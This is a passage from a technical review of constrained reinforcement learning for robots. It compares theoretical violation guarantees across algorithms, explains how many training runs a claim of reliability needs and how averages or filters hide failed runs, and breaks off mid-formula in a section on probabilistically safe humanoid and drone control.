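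The added terms also change where the learner settles. The multiplier stops changing when $J_C(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda$, so a violation of $\tau\lambda$ remains. In the toy model with a learning rate of 0.1, adding only the decay with $\tau = 0.1$ halves the oscillation about every 140 rounds and leaves cost at 25.5. With $\tau = 0.01$, cost settles at 25.05, but each halving takes about 1,400 rounds.

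For a run of $K$ episodes, Müller and colleagues set $\tau = K^{-1/7}$ and choose the learning rate and the multiplier's ceiling to match. With high probability, regret and violation are then each at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$, counted without cancellation between episodes. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and a strictly feasible policy. The learner needn't know that policy, but the theorem's settings depend on how far below the budget the policy stays.

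The share of episodes whose policies exceed the budget by more than any fixed amount therefore shrinks towards zero. Müller and colleagues describe this as approximate safety in most episodes. At a rate of $K^{0.93}$, however, it may take a very long time to reach "most". With a constant of 1, the bound still allows 38% of a million episodes to be over budget by 1 or more.

The experiment used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its reward and constraint were designed to conflict, because a learner can usually satisfy a random constraint easily. Each algorithm was tried with six combinations of settings, and the reported results are for the best combination, averaged over five runs. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept oscillating and going over budget, while the regularised one settled. The ordinary method did better on signed measures, so a researcher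 who used only those measures would have chosen the method that kept violating its constraint. The regularised method's settings were tuned by experiment, because with the theorem's settings the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

### Does a faster multiplier shrink the swings?

Müller and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the unregularised methods oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller. In earlier work on PID control, Stooke and colleagues had found that updating the multiplier faster reduced both the period and the size of the oscillations.

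The two experiments changed different things. In the primal-dual method that Müller and colleagues tested, a single learning rate controls both the policy and the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues sped up only the multiplier. In the toy model, let $p$ be the speed of the policy and $q$ the speed of the multiplier. If changes between rounds are small, cost swings around the budget with

$$\text{size} = 5\sqrt{p/q}, \qquad \text{period} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{pq}}.$$

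| Policy speed $p$ | Multiplier speed $q$ | Size of swing | Period in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 15.8 | 5 |

Speeding up the multiplier alone halves both the size and the period of the swings. Speeding up the multiplier and the policy by the same factor makes the swings faster but leaves them as large as before.

This explanation doesn't cover the other unregularised method that Müller and colleagues tested, which computes the best policy for the current multiplier from scratch in each episode and so has no policy speed. Its cost jumps between the costs of a few such policies, so the multiplier's speed would mainly affect when the jumps happen. The two studies also used very different settings, a five-state problem and simulated robots. Neither result contradicts the practical advice from PID control to add damping rather than rely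 on speed alone.

### Shrinking safety margins

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine regularisation with a safety margin $\epsilon_t$. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, targets an expected cost of $d - \epsilon_t$ in episode $t$. In the toy model with $\tau = 0.1$, a margin of 0.5 would remove the leftover violation and bring the cost back to 25.

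A margin that has to limit positive violation must be large enough in each episode, because a surplus in one can't make up for a shortage in another. Zuo and colleagues therefore work out how quickly each source of error shrinks:

| Source of error | Rate of decline |
|---|---|
| The starting policy and multiplier | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Imperfect updates | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| Limited data about the environment | $t^{-1/6}$ |
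| The regularisation itself | $t^{-1/6}$ |

They make the margin shrink as $t^{-1/6}$, up to a logarithmic factor, with a multiplying constant large enough to cover all four errors. From some episode onwards, the margin exceeds the combined error, so later policies add almost nothing to positive violation, and its total grows at most with powers of $\log K$. The margin also reduces reward in every episode, and these losses add up to regret of order $K^{5/6}$. The assumptions are the same as those of Müller and colleagues.

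"Near-constant" describes growth, not size. The proof counts every episode before a threshold $C''$ as the worst possible violation, $H$, because early margins may be so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened constraint. The threshold is of order

$$(H^3 C_B)^3 \log^{3/2}(H^3 C_B),$$

where $C_B$ is another constant that grows with the problem. Even with $C_B = 1$ and only five steps per episode, this comes to about 20 million episodes and a total violation of about 100 million. In any shorter run, the bound is no better than assuming the worst in every episode.

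In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ to make FlexDOME less cautious. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME kept violation near zero over five runs, while violation kept accumulating under an ordinary Lagrangian method and an earlier regularised one. When the budget was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the earlier regularised method. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back. The results support the design, but the theorem doesn't cover the reduced margin.

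Other methods besides FlexDOME have strong bounds on positive violation. Zuo and colleagues list several with bounds of $\sqrt{K}$ on both regret and positive violation, and a 2025 method with near-constant positive violation. Those bounds come without a last-iterate guarantee, and the 2025 method's regret bound allows cancellation. The main claim for FlexDOME is that it combines near-constant positive violation with a last-iterate guarantee.

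### Faster convergence of the final policy

Lu and colleagues focus on the final policy after training. They start from dual descent, which holds the multiplier fixed, trains the policy almost to completion, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. This avoids the oscillation but takes many policy updates per round. They show that one policy update per round is enough if the multiplier changes slowly, because the policy stays close to the best one for the current multiplier.

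They measure speed by the number of policy updates needed to bring both the reward shortfall and the violation below a target error $\varepsilon$:

| Method | Updates needed | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, environment known | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per round | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| The same, from a well-trained first policy | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times |
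| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly solved each round | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

Müller and colleagues' method is for episodes of fixed length, while Lu and colleagues study endless discounted tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Lu and colleagues' main theorems assume finite states, a strictly feasible policy and exact policy updates, which a learner with limited data can't make. They don't assume, as earlier work often does, that an episode might start in any state.

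A designer can use these results to work out how long to train before the final policy is nearly safe. The results don't limit the violations of the thousands of policies before it, so they suit training in a simulator better than learning on a real machine.

### No violation with a known safe policy

A learner with no information about its environment can't be guaranteed to stay within budget from the first episode, because any action might have a high cost. Algorithms with zero violation therefore start from a baseline, a policy already known to have an expected cost $c^0$ below the budget. For a robot, this might be a slow, hand-written controller.

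Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all past episodes.
2. It raises the estimated cost of each action by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state and at that step. With high probability, the resulting estimate of a policy's expected cost is never too low.
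3. It runs the baseline until the baseline's own raised estimate falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $d$.
4. From then on, it considers every policy whose raised cost estimate is within budget, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy in the run has an expected cost within budget. Here $\delta$ bounds the chance that any policy in the run exceeds the budget, not the share of episodes that may do so. The regret bound still grows only as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, but it is inversely proportional to $d - c^0$, the gap between the budget and the baseline's expected cost. The bound is therefore weaker when the baseline barely meets the budget, because there is little room to explore.

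The caution in step 2 is extreme. The increase for each action is

$$(1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. Take 20 states, five actions, five steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and a baseline 1 below the budget. To leave the baseline, the learner must bring the increase down to about 0.1 per step, which takes over 30 million visits to each state and action the baseline commonly uses, at each step. For any shorter run, the algorithm would simply repeat the baseline, which is safe but teaches the robot nothing new.

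Later work makes the estimates less cautious. An algorithm called DOPE improved the dependence on the number of states, and Yu and colleagues improved the dependence on episode length in DOPE+. Previous proofs allowed for the largest possible effect of a wrong transition probability at every step. Yu and colleagues use the fact that the variances of these effects have a limited total over an episode, which lowers the main part of the cost increase by a factor of order $\sqrt{H}$. Their regret bound is

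$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{d - c^0}\right),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. In the same small problem, and ignoring those factors, this is $2{,}500\sqrt{K}$. Regret can't exceed $5K$ in any case, so the bound says nothing useful before 250,000 episodes. Their cost increase also includes a term of $10^4H^2S^2$, multiplied by a squared logarithm and divided by roughly the number of visits. Here $10^4H^2S^2$ alone is 100 million. The improvement is real for very long runs, but these formulas don't show that DOPE+ would learn quickly in a short one.

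### Extending the guarantee to continuous control

A robot with continuous states never visits exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on counts. Vignola and colleagues replace the table with a model of how the robot moves. Their theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every state and action. The algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), works as follows:

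1. Before learning, it draws $M$ random functions from the model. Each is one possible version of the robot's dynamics.
2. After each episode, it narrows the range of plausible dynamics and clips every function to fit within it.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is within a tightened budget under all $M$ versions.
4. It also requires the policy to visit situations where the model is uncertain, and stops when no safe policy would teach it enough.

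If $M$ is large enough, at least one version is probably very close to the truth. A policy that is safe under all versions is safe under that version, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode. They also prove that the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the baseline through a continuous series of safe policies. It may miss a better policy that it could only reach by passing through unsafe ones.

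The proof assumes that the designer has chosen a family of functions that contains the true dynamics and knows a limit $B$ on how far, by a technical measure, the true dynamics can be from the initial model. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics this limit allows. If the robot slips on a wet floor in a way that no function in the family describes, the guarantee no longer applies.

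The required number of versions is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1 - \exp(-n(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi))\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ is a positive quantity that grows as the required closeness increases. For four variables and $\delta = 0.05$, leaving out $\phi$ altogether, this is about 9,000 versions at $B = 2$ and 200 million at $B = 3$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer versions are enough in practice.

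With Gaussian processes, SBSRL met its constraint throughout training on two simulated swing-up tasks, with five seeds each. A variant that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, with three seeds and initial training on recorded drives, SBSRL had lower collision costs than a variant that used only the mean estimate. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because it used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

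### Costly episodes that the guarantees permit

All these guarantees limit the expected cost of a policy, not the realised cost of an episode. They also rest on different assumptions:

| Result | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Signed violation, $\sqrt{K}$ | Finite states, a strictly feasible policy |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | Signed violation, constant | Finite states, a known achievable cost below budget |
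| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Positive violation, $\sqrt{K}$ | Finite states, a feasible policy |
| Müller and colleagues | Positive violation, $K^{0.93}$ | Finite states, a strictly feasible policy |
| Zuo and colleagues | Positive violation, near-constant | Finite states, a strictly feasible policy |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP; Yu and colleagues | No policy over budget | Finite states, a known safe baseline |
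| Vignola and colleagues | No policy over budget | A correct model class, a known safe baseline |

Even if every policy a learner uses stays within a budget of 25, the robot could still have a 1 in 40 chance in each episode of getting stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps, since the average cost would be 1,000 / 40 = 25. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot would spend about 250 entirely inside a hazard.

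A limit on expected cost still limits how common such episodes are. Costs are never negative, so the share of episodes that cost $x$ or more can't exceed $J_C(\pi)/x$. To guarantee from this bound alone that at most one episode in 10,000 costs 100 or more, a designer would need to keep the expected cost at or below 0.01.

In principle, a designer could instead apply the same theorems to a different cost. The state would include the running total, as in Sauté, and the only cost would be a 1 when the total first passes 25. A policy's expected cost would then be its probability of exceeding the budget, and a limit of 0.01 would hold that probability to 1% in every episode. However, learning would be slower. If each step costs 0 or 1, tracking the total up to 26 multiplies the number of states by 27, and Yu and colleagues' regret bound rises by the same factor. The baseline would also have to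 be less than 1% likely to exceed the budget, so $d - c^0$ would be at most 0.01, which raises the bound at least another hundredfold compared with a gap of 1.

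## How many training runs does a claim of reliability need?

Few of the guarantees in the previous section cover the neural networks that control simulated robots, so the evidence that these networks are safe comes from repeated training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that most studies use only 3 to 10 training runs per task, because more would often take too much computing time.

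### Episodes and training runs

The claim that PPO-Lag keeps average cost under 25 is about all the policies the algorithm might produce, and each training run provides only one of them. Running more episodes tests only that one policy. Training runs with identical settings can end with very different policies, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the robot's exploratory actions and the layouts it meets.

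More episodes give a more precise picture of the policies already trained, but no information about the ones that other runs would have produced. Suppose that true mean cost varies between policies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and that episodic cost under one policy varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the overall average is

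$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $m$ grows. For $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 20$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}} = 50$:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 4.7 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 training runs cuts it by more than half. Most published studies resemble the first row because a test episode takes much less compute than a training run. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy for 100 episodes but mostly trained three policies per method. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses 50 to 200 test episodes per run and 3 to 10 training runs. Its simulated driving tests also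 draw on the same pool of scenarios as training, so extra episodes wouldn't show how the policy performs on unfamiliar roads.

Researchers usually identify a run by its random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable, because some computations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports five pairs of reruns, in which returns differed by as much as 47%. In four of the pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other in at least one epoch.

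How much training runs differ depends on the learning method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares several ways of training a low-cost robot arm from recorded examples, without reinforcement learning, and separates differences between seeds from variation in repeated tests of one policy. With a method called ACT, four seeds trained on the same amount of data differed no more than chance would explain. With another method, SmolVLA, they differed by more than that, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

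An operator who trains in a simulator and deploys a single policy may care more about that policy than about the algorithm. In that case many test episodes are the right evidence, provided the operator didn't also use them to choose the policy. Suppose ten policies all have a true mean cost of 30 and a standard deviation of 24.5 between episodes, like the clustered policy described earlier. If the operator tests each for 20 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest average, that average will typically be about 22. The chosen policy appears to meet a budget of 25 but is no safer than the other nine. Testing it on new episodes would reveal the error.

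### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra runs help on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. They trained all eight learners on each task with 20 seeds, for a total of 1,280 runs. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average final score from the first two seeds, the first three and so on. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. They expressed each interval's half-width as a percentage of the average.

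| Seeds | Half-width, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Beyond five seeds the gains were small on most tasks. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval explains why. The interval's half-width is the standard deviation between runs multiplied by a factor that falls from 9.0 at two runs to 2.5 at three, 1.2 at five, 0.72 at ten and 0.47 at twenty. With two runs, there is almost no information about how much runs vary, so the interval is very wide. By five runs that problem is mostly gone, and halving the width again takes 13 runs in total.

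Five runs are still not many. If the average cost is 25, an interval with a half-width of 22% runs from 19.5 to 30.5, which is too wide to tell whether the method meets its budget. However, the 22% is an average over reward and cost, and the interval for cost alone could be narrower for methods that steer cost towards 25.

The half-width also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten seeds, it was about 5% in Goal and Circle but about 30% in Push, Lift and Pathway. It stayed near 30% on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, because a run occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. With two seeds, the half-width in Lift was 382%. If the 90% in the table is a simple mean of the eight tasks, Lift accounts for more than half of it, and the other seven average about 48%.

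On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. This is likely whenever failures are uncommon. If one run in ten fails badly, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time. Their close agreement will then make the method look dependable, and readers can't tell from the interval alone that it isn't.

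Comparing two methods takes more runs than describing one. The usual calculation gives the number of runs per method as

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between their averages. The factor of 16 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If mean cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, detecting a difference of 5 takes about 64 runs of each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, reaches similar numbers from its own measurements: about 100 seeds per method to establish a gain of two percentage points, and 16 for a gain of five. It also warns against putting the wrong spread into the formula. Variation between successive versions of a policy within one run, or between test questions, can't justify a number of seeds.

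Agarwal and colleagues found that the median score across games, the usual summary on the Atari benchmark they studied, needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, with little training data per game, and drew smaller samples from the results. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed runs, were too narrow with only three runs.

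### How averages and filters hide failed runs

Suppose nine training runs end with a mean cost of 10 and the tenth with 250. Their average is

$$\frac{9 \times 10 + 250}{10} = 34.$$

Nine of the ten runs were well within the budget of 25, and one was at ten times the budget. The average of 34 suggests a method that goes slightly over budget, although no run had a cost near 34. If the bad run had cost 150 instead, the average would have been 24, and the method would have passed. The standard 95% interval for the original ten runs is 34 ± 54, which extends to an impossible cost of −20, a sign that an average and an interval describe these runs poorly.

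For SAC-Lag on Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming report an average worst-decile cost of 97 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 137. Three non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2}$ times their mean, which here is also 137, and they reach that limit only if two of them are zero. Two of the runs must therefore have had a worst-decile cost close to zero and the third a cost of about 290, so no run was near the average.

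Some reporting choices remove such results altogether. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used library of safe learning algorithms, which supplied some of Tetteh and Fleming's baselines. The *Case Study* in the library's online documentation compares constrained learners on four tasks over 10 million steps and five seeds. It plots the distribution of all episodic costs, but first "filters out data points over 3 standard deviations".

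The effect of this filter is easiest to see when cost takes only two values. If a share $p$ of episodes are spikes and the others all have the same low cost, each spike lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This is more than 3 whenever $p$ is below 10%, however large the spikes are. A filter at three standard deviations would therefore delete every spike if one episode in 20 were a spike, and none if one in five were. With 1,000-step episodes, five runs of 10 million steps contain 50,000 episodes, so the filter could delete 2,500 spikes without leaving a trace in the plot. Real costs take many values, and the filter would usually remove only part of the tail.

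Filtering out the largest values is an odd choice because OmniSafe measures a learner's stability partly by its "Extremes", the largest violations of the constraint. PPO-Lag has larger extremes than a PID-controlled method in the comparison. This agrees with other results on PID control, so the ranking may well be right, but the reported extremes are probably too small for every method.

The interquartile mean has a similar effect on runs. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing rewards across many tasks because a few Atari games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, and because it needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. It remains in use. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) adopts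 it because it is less sensitive to outlying seeds than the ordinary mean.

The interquartile mean is insensitive to outliers, which is a fault when the outliers are accidents. In the ten-run example, the interquartile mean of cost is 10. With ten runs on each of eight tasks, a method could fail badly in every run on two tasks without any of those 20 costs entering the average. The CSPO results described earlier have the same weakness.

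Agarwal and colleagues also propose summaries that keep the failures, and these suit safety better:

- A **performance profile** plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. Applied to cost, the curve for the ten-run example stands at 10% for every cost from 10 up to 250. Its height at 25 is the share of runs over budget.
- The **optimality gap** is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with no credit for exceeding it. Its counterpart for safety is mean excess cost, which is 22.5 in the example.

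They also call on researchers to publish the result of every run, so that others can calculate whatever summary they need.

### Chan and colleagues' reliability measures

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for three ways a learner can be unreliable. Its performance may fluctuate during a run, differ between runs, or differ between tests of one finished policy. For each, they measure both the ordinary spread of performance and the worst outcomes.

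| Source of variation | Spread | Bad tail |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a run | Interquartile range of changes in performance, within a sliding window | CVaR of changes between evaluations; CVaR of drawdown |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of final performance across runs |
| Tests of one policy | Interquartile range across tests | CVaR across tests |

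The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the ten-run example, both percentiles are 10, so the range is zero and the runs would look perfectly consistent. But the CVaR for the worst tenth of runs is 250. Chan and colleagues pair the two measures for this reason, and recommend reporting all of their measures.

Drawdown comes from finance, where it measures how far an investment has fallen from its highest value so far. For performance $R_t$ at evaluation $t$, it is

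$$\text{drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t \le T} R_t.$$

For a cost, the equivalent is the rise above the lowest cost so far. Suppose successive evaluations give costs of 60, 30, 20, 22, 28, 40 and 24. The largest single rise is 12, from 28 to 40, but the largest rise above the previous low is 20. A measure based on single changes would understate this deterioration. Drawdown does not depend on the budget, though. A rise from 2 to 20 is nearly as large but stays within a limit of 25, so a safety report also needs CumViol or another measure of cost above the budget.

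Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 tests of each final policy. During training, SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, had the highest median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure. After training, both did relatively poorly on every reliability measure. An algorithm can therefore learn steadily and still produce policies whose results vary a lot from one test to the next. These experiments measured only reward, so they don't show which algorithm would have had the fewest cost spikes.

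Researchers outside robotics have also used these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses versions of them to study how the choice of reward affects agents that defend computer networks. It describes low spread across runs as useful partly because fewer runs are then needed to find the best agent. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the interquartile range, the CVaR of short-term changes and the CVaR of drawdown to rank algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic. In constrained learning, Tetteh and Fleming's worst-decile cost applies the last measure in the table to cost instead of reward.

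### What zero failures can show

Suppose every run in an experiment ends within budget. As with clean test episodes, a small number of clean runs doesn't rule out failures.

Let $p$ be the probability that a new training run fails. If runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the failure rate that would produce $n$ clean runs only 5% of the time:

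$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs | Failure rate still compatible with the data | Chance of a clean record if one run in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 0.2% |

For more than about 20 runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean runs.

Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if it is tail-safe in every run. With three seeds, however, a method could pass this rule and still have a failure rate of up to 63%. OQ-SAC's four successes in five runs on Walker2d are compatible with a failure rate of up to 66%. To put the upper limit on the failure rate below 5%, an experimenter needs 59 runs with no failures or 93 with one.

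Some researchers already report such limits. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each learner with 50 seeds and gives an interval for the probability that a new run would reach the second phase of its task in most test episodes. When all 50 runs do so, the interval is 92.9% to 100%, which allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%. This limit is higher than the 5.8% that the formula above gives for 50 clean runs, because a two-sided interval has a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

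A bootstrap can't replace this calculation. If an experimenter resamples five clean runs, every resample is also clean, and the interval for the failure rate extends from zero to zero. If one of ten runs fails, about 35% of resamples still contain no failure.

Small samples also make it hard to show that one method is more reliable than another. Chan and colleagues compare algorithms with permutation tests, which randomly shuffle the runs between two algorithms and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. If one method has no failures in ten runs, the other must fail in at least five of its ten for the difference to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With four failures, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 8.7% of the time.

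Fifty-nine runs used to be impractical for most research groups, but a fast simulator makes them feasible. According to Tomilin and colleagues, one 500-million-step run on Reach takes 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC on a single graphics processor. Fifty-nine runs would therefore take about 13 hours with PPO and 40 with SAC. Each total covers only one algorithm on one task, and on a physical robot the same experiment would be far slower and could cause damage.

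### Independence and changes of task

The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same process, and several common practices break this assumption. If an experimenter starts all the runs from one pretrained network, a flaw in that network can affect every run, and 59 clean runs may be little better evidence than one. The same applies to policies trained on a single recorded dataset. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* trains two methods from scratch on five amounts of data. Within each method, the five models with the same seed number start from the same weights, so they don't count as five independent runs.

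Selection also breaks the assumption. If a researcher adjusts the settings until five particular seeds all succeed, those seeds no longer provide evidence about new ones, and the final settings need to be tested on fresh seeds. Leaving out crashed runs has a similar effect if the crashes are connected with bad behaviour.

A learner's result may also depend on when training stops. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the returns of some neural-network learners varied considerably over the last 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). Choosing the best checkpoint after looking at the costs hides failures, just as choosing the best run does.

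Even a perfect set of runs supports a conclusion only about the same algorithm, settings, training length and task. A small change in settings can alter how algorithms rank. On Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a PPO setting that limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. More seeds at the original setting would have confirmed the original ranking without showing that it depended on the setting.

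Pooling runs from several tasks tightens the upper limit on their average failure rate, but not on the rate for any one task. Ten clean runs on each of eight tasks make 80, which puts the limit on the average at about 4%. The limit for any one task, from its own ten runs, is still 26%, because the failures could all be concentrated there.

For a claim about reliability on a new task, the number of tasks tested matters more than the number of runs. If the eight tasks were a random sample from some larger family, and the method were truly reliable on all eight, it could still be unreliable on up to 31% of the family, by the formula with $n = 8$. Even this weak conclusion is doubtful, because designers choose benchmark tasks to be interesting and solvable rather than at random. Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a larger change still, and no number of simulated runs provides a statistical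 bound on reliability on the robot.

### A reporting protocol

A report that lets readers judge reliability for themselves doesn't need elaborate statistics:

1. **Decide the rules before training.** The experimenter should fix the number of runs, the settings, the checkpoint to test and the definition of failure, such as a mean cost above 25. A run that crashes or learns nothing stays in the results.
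2. **Show every run.** For each one, a table or a plot should give the return, the mean cost, the excess cost during training and the number of test episodes. With ten runs this takes ten rows.
3. **Give the share of runs that violate the budget, with its upper limit.** In the ten-run example, one run in ten failed, and the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.
4. **Report the worst run separately.** Its cost of 250 belongs next to the average of 34, with its training curve, because the curve may show whether the policy never learned to avoid hazards or learned and then got worse.
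5. **Calculate the tail within each run before combining runs.** The report should give the worst-decile cost of each policy and the highest cost of any single episode.

The last step matters because two different situations can look the same when their episodes are pooled. In one, nine policies never incur a cost and the tenth has a cost of 100 in every episode. In the other, all ten policies have a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten. The pooled mean is 10 and the pooled worst-decile cost is 100 in both. In the first situation, the operator can identify the bad policy with a few test episodes and discard it. In the second, all ten policies are equally risky, so the operator has no safe one to choose.

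## What happens with real robots and language models?

In a simulator, a researcher can repeat a training run dozens of times, read the exact cost of every step, and let the robot crash without damaging anything. Crashes on a physical robot cause real damage. A language model's answers can also do harm, but no sensor measures that harm.

### A limit on the chance of ever being unsafe

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for two robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and the small Crazyflie drone. They wanted the probability of any unsafe step in an episode to be at most $\delta$, which was 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

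The direct way is to charge one cost to any episode with an unsafe step. They found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Instead, they charge every step. In an episode of $H$ steps,

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta/H & \text{if step } t \text{ is unsafe,} \\ -\delta/H & \text{if it is safe,} \end{cases}$$

and the expected total must be at most zero. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps, the total is $N - \delta$, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. Since $N$ is at least 1 in any episode with an unsafe step,

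$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \delta.$$

An ordinary cumulative budget can enforce a limit on probability if it is small enough. The humanoid's budget is 0.1 unsafe steps per ten-second episode of 500 steps, which is 125 times stricter per step than the usual 25 per 1,000 steps.

The conversion is stricter than necessary when unsafe steps cluster. If the humanoid drops below its minimum height for half a second at a time, each violation lasts 25 steps. It is then allowed to violate the limit in only 0.4% of episodes, although the designer would have accepted 10%.

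In the experiments, a smoother version of the cost also encourages the robot to keep away from the edge of the safe region. Mestres and colleagues discount costs by 0.99 per step because this worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee. With discounting, the limit on the probability becomes

$$\delta \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{-k},$$

which for the humanoid is $0.1 \times 30 = 3$. A probability can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. The program's own estimate is more sensible than the formula suggests. It averages costs over short stretches that can fall anywhere in an episode, so late violations still count, but the theorem doesn't cover that estimate.

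### From the simulator to the machine

Mestres and colleagues trained the policies entirely in simulation, using mjlab for the humanoid and IsaacLab for the drone. They varied friction, disturbances, sensor errors and delays during training so that the policies would cope with differences between the simulator and the real machine. They then deployed the policies without further training.

| Task | Safe region | $\delta$ | Simulated steps per run |
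|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, pressure centred within the feet's support area | 0.1 | 520 million |
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 590 million |
| Crawling | Body and head no higher than 0.2 m | 0.1 | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 790 million |

At 50 steps per second, one squatting run would take a real humanoid 137 days without a break.

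The algorithm, RSGF-RL, acts as a filter on PPO's updates. A proposed change $\xi$ to the network's parameters must satisfy

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

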